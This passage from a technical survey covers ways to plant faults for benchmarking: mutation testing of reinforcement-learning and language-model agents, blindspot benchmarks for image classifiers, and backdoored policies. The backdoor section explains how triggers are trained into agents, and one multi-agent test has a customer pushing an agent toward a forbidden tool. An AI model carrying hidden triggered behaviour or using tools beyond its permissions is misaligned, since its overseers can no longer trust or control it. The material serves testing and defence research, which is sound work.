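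RLMutation can also put two faults into the same agent to make a "higher-order" mutant, which resembles the several-faults design described earlier. Tambon and colleagues combined only faults that some but not all test environments had killed, which gave 12 pairs under the reward test and 23 under the distance test. They call a pair "subsuming" if fewer environments kill it than kill at least one of its two faults, and 22 of the 35 pairs were subsuming.

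They describe subsuming pairs as harder to kill than their components, but the definition doesn't guarantee that. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 kill fault A, and environments 3 and 4 kill fault B. If environments 1, 2 and 3 kill the pair, it is subsuming, because three environments kill it while four kill at least one of its components. Yet the pair is no harder to kill than A alone. Only two of the 35 pairs met a stricter condition, under which an environment kills the pair only if it also kills both components separately.

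The result is still relevant to masking, because in every subsuming pair, at least one environment that had killed an agent with only one of the faults failed to kill an agent with both. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since 20 new agents were trained for each pair and some verdicts must have been close to the threshold. But anyone who plants several training faults in one agent should expect them to interact.

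### How μPRL works

μPRL, the tool that Thomas and colleagues presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE in May 2025, combines DeepCrime's reliance on real faults with a definition of a kill based on failures. They searched software repositories for faults that developers had actually made in reinforcement-learning programs and sorted them into a taxonomy. From this they derived 15 mutation operators and implemented eight. Besides shortening the training, the operators alter settings such as the discount factor.

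For each mutant, they train ten pairs of agents. The original and the mutant in a pair share a random seed, so they start from the same initial conditions. This removes some of the random variation that affected the ratio rule, but not all of it, because the two networks differ as soon as the fault affects a weight, and the agents then gather different experience.

Both agents in a pair then run from the same starting situations, and the researchers count successes and failures. Suppose there are 20 situations and the results are:

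| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 19 | 1 |
| Mutant | 12 | 8 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the fault made no difference and the nine failures fell at random among the 40 runs. There are 273,438,880 ways to place nine failures among 40 runs, and the original gets at most one failure in 2,687,360 of them, a probability of 0.0098. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives about 0.02, so these tests distinguish the mutant from the original at the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the mutant had failed six times instead of eight, the probability would have been 0.09, which is too high to distinguish them at that cut-off.

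The researchers repeat this for all ten pairs. The killing rate is the share of pairs in which the test finds a difference, and its threshold is 0.5. If seven pairs differ, the rate is 0.7 and the mutant is killed, but if only three differ, it survives.

Failures suit a benchmark better than rewards do, because a search for defects looks for failures. An agent can lose a few points of reward by landing slowly without doing anything a tester would object to. But Fisher's test can't detect a difference without a fair number of failures. If the original never fails, the mutant has to fail about five or six times, however large the test set. The braking fault from the driving example, which causes a crash in 1 of 100 random drives, would need around 600 drives to produce that many crashes, and the cyclist fault around 600,000. In an agent that otherwise never crashes, one crash would be enough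 to reveal either fault. So this kind of testing favours common faults, unless the search is good at finding the situations that trigger rare ones.

Thomas and colleagues remove the mutants that are likely to be equivalent before scoring a set of tests, so the mutation score is the share of the remaining mutants that the tests kill. They also use a 90% rule, like DeepCrime's, to identify trivial mutants.

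They judge the mutants themselves by how well this score separates good tests from poor ones:

sensitivity = (score of strong tests − score of weak tests) ÷ score of strong tests

If ten mutants remain after filtering, and the weak tests kill two and the strong tests kill eight, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8 and the sensitivity is 0.75. A sensitivity of zero means the weak tests scored as well as the strong ones, so the mutants don't help in choosing between them. On the spacecraft task, the average scores mentioned earlier, 0.08 for easy starting situations and 0.73 for hard ones, give a sensitivity of 0.89.

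Average sensitivity ranged from 0.11, for DQN agents on CartPole, to 1.00, for agents trained with the SAC algorithm to control a simulated human body (the Humanoid task). When Thomas and colleagues repeated the comparison with RLMutation's mutants, average sensitivity never exceeded 0.04. This may be because, as Tambon's own results suggest, a mutant trained on scrambled observations at every step will probably fail even in easy situations, so weak tests kill it as readily as strong ones.

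The comparison is good evidence that milder, more realistic settings make more useful mutants. It is weaker evidence about the strong tests, because sensitivity is a ratio that equals 1.00 whenever the weak tests kill no mutants and the strong tests kill some, even if only one in ten. The low figure for CartPole suggests that the same kind of operator can be informative on one task and nearly useless on another. Balancing a pole may be too easy for the choice of starting situation to matter much.

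### Newer operators and better choices of mutants

More than half of the papers that *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (2026) reviews appeared in 2023 and 2024, and new mutation tools have appeared since. *DRLMutation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest set of mutation operators for agents. It combines different things to change, ways of changing them and ways of injecting the change, which gives 107 usable operators. These act on the training process or on the finished agent. In tests across five environments, from CartPole to the CARLA driving simulator, most of the operators could damage the agent's decisions without disturbing its training. A developer who looked only at the training curves might not notice anything wrong with such an agent, so it is a suitable test for a search.

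Another advantage of operators that act on the finished agent is that the original and the mutant are the same network apart from the edit, so there is no random variation from training to average out. If both start from the same situation, with the same random events, and only the mutant crashes, the edit caused the crash. MuFF works this way for image classifiers. It also uses a binary search to adjust the strength of each change until the mutant is hard to kill, so users don't have to pick the settings by hand.

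A larger set of operators doesn't by itself make a better benchmark, because many of the mutants may be too easy or may die on the same tests as each other. Ahmed and Makedonski propose a way to choose, which they tested on deep-learning models rather than agents. They score each mutant for resistance:

resistance = (1 − *S*) × (1 − *C*)

Here *S* is the probability that a test kills the mutant, averaged over all the tests. *C* measures how indiscriminate the tests that kill it are. Each test has an average probability of killing a mutant, taken over all the mutants, and *C* is the average of these probabilities over the tests, with more weight given to tests that are more likely to kill this mutant. If *S* = 0.05 and the tests that kill the mutant also kill 60% of the others, it scores 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If they kill only 10% of the others, it scores 0.86.

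They also measured how closely each mutant's pattern of killing tests matches that of a real fault, and used both measures to decide which versions of each operator to keep. On held-out real faults, keeping only those versions reduced the number of mutants to generate by up to 55.6%, while typical resistance and realism stayed about the same.

The same sum would work for agents, with starting situations as the tests. The second factor matters most for a benchmark of distinct faults, because it raises the sum for mutants that fail in situations where the others don't. If every mutant failed in the same situations, a search could kill them all by finding one of those situations.

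### Why a kill doesn't identify a fault

A typical training fault is unlikely to cause failures only in its own set of situations. One such fault is a discount factor that is too low. The discount factor is the number by which an agent multiplies a future reward once for every step it has to wait. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 61% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about half of one percent at 0.9. An agent trained with the lower value gives almost no weight to landing safely 50 steps later, and this will affect how it flies from nearly every starting position. Stopping training early also leaves a policy that is worse at many things.

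A kill therefore shows only that the mutant fails more often than the original on a set of tests. In the table of 40 runs, the mutant failed eight times and the original once. One of the mutant's failures may come from the same situation that made the original fail, and others may come from random variation in that mutant's training. The statistical test can show that the difference is too large to be chance, but it can't identify which failures the injected fault caused.

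With single-fault copies, the builders can report how many mutants a search killed, but that number doesn't measure how many different problems the search found. Suppose eight faults, including shorter training and a lower discount factor, each produce a lander that tips over on steep slopes. A search that tries only steep slopes will kill all eight mutants and score 100%, even though it found only one kind of failure. On a real agent with eight unrelated defects, the same search might find only one.

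The several-faults design is worse. If an agent trained for half the usual time with too low a discount factor crashes 500 times, many of the crashes may not belong to either fault alone, because they might not have happened without both. Nobody can then calculate a discovery rate, because it is unclear whether the search has found one fault or two.

Even the number of injected faults is debatable, because one training mistake can leave a policy with several separate weaknesses, such as landing too fast from the left and drifting off the pad in low gravity. The builders record one fault, since correcting one line and retraining would remove both. Someone who has only the finished policy and wants to know when it is unsafe would count two.

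Thomas and colleagues built μPRL to grade test generators by how well they expose weakened agents, so none of this is a flaw in it. But a benchmark of distinct faults needs faults with narrower effects, or at least a check on how narrow they are. DeepCrime's killing probability could provide the check. For each starting situation, the builders would count how many of the ten pairs have an original that succeeds and a mutant that fails. A general weakening would give low values across most situations, whereas a narrow fault would give high values in one region and values near zero elsewhere. The lander that failed mostly in weak gravity suggests that some training faults do have such a region, but it was discovered only after the mutants had been trained and tested.

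Some of DeepMutation's data operators come closer to choosing the region beforehand. Ma and colleagues let these operators delete or mislabel training examples from only one class, such as images of sevens, which should make the network do badly mainly on sevens. Similarly, a driving agent trained without any wet roads would probably brake too late in the rain, so its builders would know before testing to expect crashes in wet weather.

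## Injecting faults that appear only on known inputs

Benchmark builders can make a model fail on one defined region of inputs and behave well everywhere else. If a classifier mislabels every picture that contains both a square and a circle, and almost no others, anyone can tell from the picture whether a failure belongs to the planted fault. Builders can also plant several such faults in one model and still tell them apart, as long as the regions don't overlap.

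The most thorough benchmark of this kind is for image classifiers, which give one answer per picture and never act in an environment.

### How SpotCheck plants a fault

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built SpotCheck to compare methods for finding a classifier's blindspots. A blindspot is a set of images that a person could describe in words and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest. Each method takes a classifier and some labelled images, and reports groups of images that may be blindspots.

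SpotCheck generates images that each have a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text. Their features include whether a circle is present, whether the text is blue or orange, and whether the square is solid or striped. In each dataset, six to eight features vary at random between two values and the rest stay fixed. The classifier decides whether the image contains a square.

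A faulty region is a set of images that share five to seven feature values, for example a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. Plumb and colleagues give every training image in the region the wrong label and every other image the right one, so the network learns the wrong answer as part of its task. The test images all have correct labels. The researchers then check that accuracy is about 99% outside the regions and near zero inside.

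They use this check to rule out faulty regions that they didn't plant, which they can do only because they know every feature that varies. The check could still miss one small region. Each feature value halves the number of matching images, so a region defined by seven values contains roughly 1 image in 128, or 0.8%, and a 1% error rate is just high enough to include one more region of that size.

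Mislabelling every image in a region is a crude way to make a fault, but the gentler ways often failed. Plumb and colleagues tried three of them on 50 sets of planned faults:

| Training images in the faulty region | Models that learned all the planned faults |
|---|---|
| Half have the wrong label | 36 of 50 |
| 30% have the wrong label | 5 of 50 |
| None, because the builders left the region out | 0 of 50 |

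In the last row, the classifiers coped with combinations of features they had never seen, probably because they had seen each feature separately. A driving agent that has never seen a wet road may not cope as well, but anyone who leaves wet roads out of its training to make it fail on them would still have to check that it does.

Planted regions also need to have only one correct description. Suppose a classifier fails whenever a picture contains a circle or text. The builders may have planted "any circle" and "text without a circle". A method that reports "any text" and "a circle without text" has described the same behaviour equally well, but it would get credit for neither region under SpotCheck's scoring. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by making any two regions differ in the values of at least two features. Real faults may be harder to separate. *HiBug2* (2025) groups a vision model's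 errors by tags such as colour and pose. When it repaired one group of errors, accuracy also rose on groups that shared a tag with it, so the groups were not separate bugs.

### Precision, recall and discovery rate

SpotCheck's scoring starts by comparing each reported group *G* with each true region *R*:

precision of *G* for *R* = images in both *G* and *R* ÷ images in *G*

A group belongs to a region if this precision is at least 0.8. The next formula pools all the groups that belong to the region:

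recall of *R* = images of *R* in at least one group that belongs to *R* ÷ images in *R*

A method covers a region if the recall is also at least 0.8. Two rates then describe the method's whole report:

discovery rate = true regions covered ÷ all true regions

false discovery rate = reported groups that belong to no region ÷ all reported groups

Recall is included because a precise group can still mislead. If a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, a method can report only the 10% it gets wrong, and a developer may conclude that the classifier fails on all such pictures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites later work by Johnson and colleagues, which found that models often do not underperform on the complete concept behind a reported group.

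For a worked example, suppose a classifier has three planted regions: A with 100 test images, B with 50 and C with 40. A method reports three groups, in this order of importance:

| Reported group | Images | From A | From B | From C | From elsewhere | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.89 |

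Groups 2 and 3 both belong to A. If they share no images, together they hold 85 of A's 100 images, so the method covers A, although neither group would have been enough alone. Plumb and colleagues allow groups to be combined this way because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. Group 1 merges B and C and belongs to neither. The discovery rate and the false discovery rate are both 1/3.

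Group 1 counts as a false discovery even though every image in it is a failure caused by a planted fault. That seems right for a benchmark of distinct faults, since a developer looking at the group would probably see one muddled problem where there are two.

However, the false discovery rate can miss such merging, because Plumb and colleagues compute it only over the top-ranked groups needed for the discovery rate. If the merged group had ranked last, it would have been left out of the calculation and the false discovery rate would have been zero.

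### What the methods found

Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 classifiers with one to three planted regions each, and let each method report up to ten groups. Their own method, PlaneSpot, reduces the classifier's internal representation of each image to a two-dimensional point, then clusters the images using those points and the classifier's confidence. The table also has results for photographs.

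| Method | Discovery rate, drawn images | False discovery rate, drawn images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

On the drawn images, every method's discovery rate fell as the number of planted regions rose from one to three. Merging was a large part of the reason. In the regions that a method failed to cover, the average share of images placed in a merged group ranged from 33% for Spotlight to 57% for PlaneSpot. Plumb and colleagues examined PlaneSpot's maps for the ten classifiers where it merged most. In eight of them, they could easily see the true regions as separate patches, which means the clustering step had merged them.

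All the methods except Spotlight also did worse on regions that more features defined, which are rarer.

These discovery rates are probably higher than most users would get, because Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 other classifiers whose faults they knew, and someone with an ordinary classifier has no known faults to tune on. Tuning made a big difference. Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.49 with one of its settings at 0.005, 0.88 at 0.02 and 0.48 at 0.04.

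### Photographs

The photographs come from COCO, a large public collection with labels for the objects in each picture. The classifiers had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the planted regions were sets such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Plumb and colleagues again mislabelled the training images in each region. They counted a region as learned if the classifier's recall was at least 20 percentage points lower inside it than outside. This test is much looser than near-zero accuracy, but this time only 65 of 90 classifiers learned all their intended faults.

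Throwing out the other 25 can distort a comparison. The narrower regions, which are defined by two objects, were harder to plant, especially in classifiers meant to have several regions. They made up 54% of the successfully planted regions in classifiers with one region but only 40% in those with three. Comparing these two groups would therefore mix the effect of the number of regions with the effect of how narrow they are. Plumb and colleagues trained further sets of classifiers that varied one factor and held the other fixed, and found that more regions and narrower regions each still made discovery harder.

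They also lowered both scoring thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5, but the methods still found far less than on the drawn images. Domino and Spotlight swapped places in the ranking. Further tests suggested that this was partly because Domino uses a representation from CLIP, a network trained on photographs and captions from the web.

A false discovery rate can't be calculated here because a classifier of real photographs has native faults that nobody has listed. A reported group outside the planted regions may therefore be a mistake or a real discovery. The planted faults still give a discovery rate, but that rate doesn't count any native faults a method finds.

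### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built an earlier and larger benchmark for their method, Domino, with 1,235 test settings drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made models fail by making a subgroup rare in the training data, letting the right answer correlate with something irrelevant, or mislabelling up to 30% of a subgroup. A subgroup that is rare in the training data seems much closer to an ordinary accident than one with every label wrong. They also simulated some models by drawing predictions at random, with extra errors inside the subgroup, so that no native faults would confuse the result.

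However, as Plumb and colleagues point out, the benchmark's models had only one planted fault each, so it could show whether a method finds a fault but not whether it merges two. Its score is also more lenient. For each true region, it takes the reported group that matches best and measures what share of that group's top ten images lie in the region. If the region is "people wearing glasses" and the method returns ten men wearing glasses, the score is perfect, even though a developer may wrongly conclude that the classifier treats men and women differently.

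On this benchmark, Domino identified 36% of the planted regions, and earlier methods identified at most 23%. But when the fault came from an irrelevant correlation in photographs, a baseline that simply sorted images by true and predicted label did better than Domino's clustering step.

The ranking of methods has not carried over well between benchmarks either. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) introduced a new method and compared it with three others on 886 public settings from a successor to Domino's benchmark. The new method had the highest precision, followed by Domino and Spotlight. PlaneSpot, which had come first on SpotCheck, was usually last. The two benchmarks differ in their images, faults and scores, so it is hard to say which difference changed the ranking.

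Recent work still relies mainly on the top-ten score. One reason, according to *GH-ESD* (2025), is that reported and true regions can split or merge, so measured recall depends on the rule for matching them. SpotCheck's rule lets several groups match the same true region but never lets one group count as finding two regions, which makes it the better choice for counting distinct faults.

### Overriding an agent's actions

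The same idea should work for agents, because an agent's faults can also occur in a particular region of states. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a blind spot as a region where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment differed from the real world. Its example is a driving agent whose simulator had no ambulances. That agent can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, so it will drive the same way on both.

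The simplest way to plant such a fault is to leave the policy alone and override what it does. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, give the rule:

action in state *s* = a default action, if *s* is in the chosen set; otherwise the policy's own action

They used it to work out which of a policy's decisions matter, not to plant faults, but it would serve for both.

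Suppose a driving policy has no native faults and brakes in good time for junctions. The builders put a small program, called a wrapper, between the policy and the car. The wrapper passes every action through unchanged unless the road is wet, the car is doing more than 40 km/h and a junction is between 20 and 40 metres ahead. When all three conditions hold, it makes the car hold its speed. A second override could make the car finish a turn whenever a cyclist is within 10 metres on the inside.

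Injecting the fault with a wrapper requires no training, so the agent can't fail to learn the fault, and the wrapper can log every step at which it intervenes. But while an image is either in a region or not, an agent has to reach the region, and its actions afterward affect the result.

**Reachability.** Suppose the policy always slows to 35 km/h in the rain, so the car never enters the region that triggers the override. The faulty agent then behaves exactly like the original, which makes it an equivalent mutant. If the builders run 100,000 random drives and the log stays empty, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random drives enter the region, but they can't conclude that none do.

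Pouget and colleagues avoid this by choosing states for the set only as the agent visits them. Regions chosen this way will tend to be ones the agent visits often, which is a drawback for a benchmark because the rare faults are the ones that separate a good search from random testing. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes a similar dilemma in ordinary software. Tools that insert bugs along a recorded run of a program can't put any in code that the run didn't reach, while tools that insert bugs anywhere can't determine whether any input can trigger them.

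**Recovery.** When the car is 20 metres from the junction, the policy takes over again and brakes. If the wet road allows a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance in metres is the square of the speed in metres per second, divided by 10. At 45 km/h (12.5 metres per second), the car needs about 16 metres and stops in time. At 60 km/h, it needs about 28 metres and slides 8 metres into the junction. So the override acts at any speed above 40 km/h, but the car enters the junction only above about 51 km/h, and even then there may be no other traffic to hit.

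The trigger rate is therefore a product:

trigger rate = chance of entering the region × chance of failure after entering

If 1 in 200 random drives enters the region and 1 in 5 of those crashes, the trigger rate is 1 in 1,000. Builders who measure only how often the override acts would think the fault is five times easier to find than it is.

Many overrides would do no harm. Pouget and colleagues ranked states by how much the policy's decision mattered, then replaced the decisions in the lowest-ranked states with a default action. Their agents, which played Atari games among other tasks, often performed about as well with 90% of states overridden this way. Builders who pick regions without checking could easily pick harmless ones.

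**Delayed failure.** The car may also slide through the junction, swerve round a van and leave the road six seconds later on a dry bend. The crash state then includes neither the wet road nor the junction that triggered the fault, so a search that groups failures by their final states would put this crash with unrelated ones. The builders need to check the log as well as the crash to credit the search with finding the fault.

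*PolicyCleanse* (2022) found such delays in policies trained to contain faults. After an opponent's behaviour triggered the fault, the agent got worse over several steps before it failed. The paper found that the faulty behaviour was hard to recognise at the first step and that it was safer to look at the total reward after 40 steps or more.

SpotCheck's test of accuracy inside and outside the region therefore has to change for an agent. The builders would compare whole drives from the same starts with the wrapper on and off. They would expect extra failures only in drives that enter the region, but shouldn't expect every such drive to fail.

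A fault added by a wrapper also has a sharp boundary, which a learned fault may lack. At 39 km/h, just outside the fault's range, the car drives perfectly, so a search that looks for slightly worse driving near a fault has nothing to follow. The fault is also not in the network's weights, so a search that inspects the network itself cannot find it.

### Policies with trained-in faults

Some published policies have a fault in their weights that appears only in a limited region of inputs. They come from security research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger. Both the attacker and a benchmark builder want the agent to behave normally until the trigger appears.

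For a benchmark, the trigger must be something that can occur in the agent's ordinary environment, or no search over starting situations could produce it. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, trained agents with such triggers. One agent crosses a grid to a green square while avoiding squares of lava. In some layouts the lava forms a cross or a T, and training rewarded the agent for walking into that pattern after seeing it. After training, it reached the goal in 97 of 100 runs without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 runs with it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained a similar agent. Without the cross, it succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 runs, as did an agent that had no backdoor.

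*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covers four environments and reports how often training instilled the fault. Training counted as successful if the policy showed the faulty behaviour in at least 95% of triggered runs.

| Environment | What sets off the fault | Policies that learned it |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Altered numbers in the agent's observations | 242 of 450 (54%) |
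| Randomized LavaWorld | A pattern of lava squares, such as a cross | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | A pattern of colours on the walls | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Two moving blocks that hold fixed positions around a robot | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

The 13% figure mostly reflects failure to learn the fault, since 84% of the same policies learned the ordinary task. A benchmark that keeps only the policies that learned their fault may end up with the faults that were easiest to learn, as with the COCO classifiers.

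Reachability was also a problem in Randomized LavaWorld, where an agent could get to the goal without ever seeing the cross, in which case it behaved correctly. Ashcraft and colleagues placed the cross in or near the agent's view during training. In testing, they recorded whether the agent had seen it and scored the run accordingly.

In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. The faulty agent chooses the wrong one if certain wall squares have certain colours. At first, agents often also chose wrongly when the walls only resembled this trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by adding training runs in which the walls nearly matched the trigger and the right choice was rewarded. This sharpens the boundary between inputs that trigger the fault and inputs that don't, though they don't report exactly where it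 lies.

Builders can also use the wall colours to set how often the trigger occurs. Each square takes one of six colours at random, so a three-square trigger appears in 1 of 216 random runs and a nine-square trigger in about 1 of 10 million. Random testing would find the three-square trigger quickly but would be very unlikely to find the nine-square one.

Some of these faults cause failures after their trigger has disappeared. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two that a US government research programme used to test backdoor detectors. In Randomized LavaWorld, the altered reward lasted until the end of the run, even after the cross that triggered it was out of sight. In Colorful Memory, the agent has to remember the coloured squares because it can't see them when it makes its choice. The US standards institute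 NIST has published a set of the LavaWorld agents, a known percentage of which carry a known trigger.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) comes closest to a search benchmark. It trains ten faulty policies for each of several tasks, including two simulated walking robots, then uses a planning algorithm to search for what triggers each fault. Its oracle depends on the task. For the humanoid robot, a trigger counts if the robot falls over. For the four-legged robot, the drop in reward must stand out clearly from the results of 500 random action sequences.

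Most of this research is about detecting or removing a backdoor in a policy, and one backdoor is enough for that. A benchmark of distinct faults needs several in the same agent. This appears feasible, since *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports policies with more than one trigger, each with its own faulty action.

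## Injecting faults into language-model agents

Benchmark builders can plant a fault in a language-model agent without retraining the model, by editing the agent's written instructions, list of tools or settings. They know exactly which line they changed and can often predict which conversations the change will affect. For example, if they remove an airline agent's tool for cancelling bookings, they should see failures when customers try to cancel.

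### What builders can change

| Part of the agent | Example of a planted fault |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Delete the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule |
| Tools | Remove the cancelling tool, or make it return wrong data |
| Permissions | Let the agent that answers general questions change seat bookings |
| Handoffs | Remove the route from the reception agent to a specialist |
| Context | Keep only the last four turns of the conversation |
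| Model | Replace the model with an older one |

*AgentAssay* defines twelve mutation operators in four classes. The prompt operators replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text or drop an instruction. The tool operators remove a tool, reorder the list of tools or put misleading information in a tool's description. The model operators replace the model with one of similar ability or a weaker one. The context operators truncate the input, add irrelevant documents to it or shuffle its contents.

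Some of these changes are not faults. For example, replacing "summarize" with "condense" in a prompt should not change how a good agent behaves. If a test kills this synonym mutant, the agent is sensitive to wording, but the test has not found an injected defect. Changing the model, like cutting a policy's training short, can affect every task a little, so it is a poor stand-in for one distinct fault. Deleting a rule or removing a tool is much closer to a distinct fault.

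Resilience tests such as ReliabilityBench, described in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), make an agent's tools fail. Mutation tests can also break a tool, but the broken tool then counts as the defect.

### Random variation between runs

An unedited language-model agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task. A difference between one run of the original and one run of the mutant is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

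Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven faults in an airline's customer-service agent, one per copy, and ran each test once on each version. One copy lacked the cancelling tool, which seven of the 50 hand-written tasks involved. The original passed three of those seven tasks, and the faulty copy passed none. But the faulty copy passed more tasks overall, 27 to the original's 25, because it passed 27 of the other 43 tasks and the original passed 22, probably by chance. When Yadav ran the seven tasks three more times, the faulty copy failed all 21 runs and the original passed only three, all on the same task, so the original's first three passes were partly luck.

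Yadav counted a fault as detected if the pass rate over all tasks fell by more than 10 percentage points and a confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. By this rule, the hand-written tasks detected none of the seven faults. A set of 90 tasks generated by a language model detected only the fault that made the agent transfer every customer to a human.

A narrow fault may be unable to satisfy such a rule, however badly it breaks the agent. The largest drop it can cause on the tasks it affects is

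ceiling = affected tasks that the original passes ÷ all tasks

Twelve of the generated tasks involved the cancelling tool, and the original agent passed eight of them. If the faulty copy failed all eight, the pass rate would fall by 8/90, or 8.9 points, still below the threshold. Yadav could list the affected tasks for five of the faults, and four of those could lower the pass rate by at most 10 points. A benchmark of distinct faults should consist mostly of narrow ones, so a suite's overall pass rate is a bad way to decide whether the suite has found them.

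Comparing the two versions task by task avoids this problem but makes a false alarm more likely. *AgentAssay* runs both versions many times on each task. It counts the mutant as killed if, on at least one task, the verdict changes, the pass rate differs significantly and by some minimum amount, or the distribution of outputs or steps differs significantly. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and there are 50 tasks, an unedited copy has a 92% chance of appearing to differ from the original on at least one. *AgentAssay* corrects for this when it combines verdicts across a suite, but not in its definition of a kill.

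The verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive) can also change by chance. An agent passes a task if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 85% and 200 runs, 180 successes give a pass and 179 give an inconclusive verdict. One chance failure could therefore kill a mutant that is identical to the original.

More runs reduce the noise, but the number needed can be large. By the paper's formula, detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, takes about 215 runs of each version on each task. A sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough, needs fewer. In the paper's experiments it stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, but the agents passed every run, so there was little uncertainty about their success rates.

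The mutation score leaves out equivalent mutants, as it does for ordinary programs. No number of runs can prove that two randomly behaving agents are equivalent, so *AgentAssay* presumes that a mutant is equivalent to the original agent if a fixed number of runs on a fixed set of tasks shows no significant difference between them. The paper acknowledges that this rule can exclude mutants with subtle faults and so inflate the score.

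The paper reports no measured mutation score. Its 7,605 runs cover five models and three kinds of task, and it leaves experiments with deliberately worsened agents to future work. Comparing summaries of how agents behaved detected changes 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates never did. But without planted changes to check against, nobody can tell how many of those detections were false alarms.

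### Faults in a team of agents

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh plant faults in teams of agents that pass a conversation from one to another. Their running example is an airline's customer-service team. A triage agent receives every customer and hands the conversation to either an FAQ agent or a seat-booking agent, and both can hand it back. Only the FAQ agent is allowed to use the tool that looks up answers, and only the seat-booking agent is allowed to use the tool that changes seats.

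This design gives 13 things to test: whether a conversation reaches each of the three agents, whether each specialist uses its tool, whether each of the four handoffs happens, and whether each of the four forbidden combinations stays blocked. A language model writes one customer message for each. In one message, for example, the customer tries to get the FAQ agent to change a seat.

Fourteen operators then make 35 mutants of the team, each with one fault.

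| Part changed | Operator | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove a handoff | 4 |
| | Send the conversation to a different agent | 4 |
| | Reverse a handoff | 0 |
| | Add a handoff that should not exist | 3 |
| Tools | Remove an agent's access to a tool | 2 |
| | Give the agent access to a different tool instead | 2 |
| | Make a tool return an error or malformed data | 4 |
| | Rename a tool | 2 |
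| Restrictions | Turn a restriction into a permission | 4 |
| | Turn a permission into a restriction | 2 |
| | Remove a restriction without granting permission | 4 |
| Agents | Remove an agent | 2 |
| | Swap two agents' instructions | 0 |
| | Clear an agent's instructions | 2 |

Two operators produce no faults here. Every handoff already has a counterpart in the other direction, and the two specialists have the same short instructions, so swapping them has no effect.

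Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three kill criteria, which they score separately:

- **Coordination.** The mutant's agents call different tools, run into different restrictions or make different handoffs. If the handoff to the FAQ agent is missing, a customer's question never reaches it.
- **Outcome.** The team refuses a task that the original completed, or the reverse, or its steps come in a different order. When the lookup tool returns an error, the FAQ agent may call the same tool as before and still be unable to answer.
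- **Safety.** An agent successfully calls a tool that the original design forbids it to use, as when the FAQ agent changes a seat.

Each message is run three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A message kills the mutant under the coordination or outcome criterion if at least two of the mutant's three runs differ from what the original did in most of its runs.

The majority vote removes some of the random variation, but not all of it. If an agent takes an unusual route in 20% of its runs, an unedited copy would differ in at least two runs out of three about 10% of the time. With five relevant messages, there is about a 42% chance that at least one kills the unedited copy. Larger suites have more chances of such a false kill, so this noise biases results towards them.

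A mutant counts toward the denominator only if at least one relevant message kills it, meaning a message about the part that changed. This excludes truly equivalent mutants, but it also excludes faults that only an unusual message would reveal, and a benchmark for searches should keep those faults.

The main experiment used ten teams with 49 agents in total, all running on GPT-4.1 mini. It covered 1,084 mutants and took 29,601 agent runs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared four test suites that draw on the same pool of messages. The last row of the table gives the number of mutants in each denominator.

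| Suite | Messages included | Coordination | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | Those for agents within two handoffs of the first agent, and for their tools | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-completion | One or two per agent | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 10% of all messages | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | All messages | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *Killable mutants* | | 983 | 1,010 | 177 |

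The full suite gets perfect scores by construction, because a mutant counts only if some relevant message kills it, and the full suite contains every message. If the 101 mutants that no message killed under the coordination criterion had been counted, the full suite would have scored 0.907.

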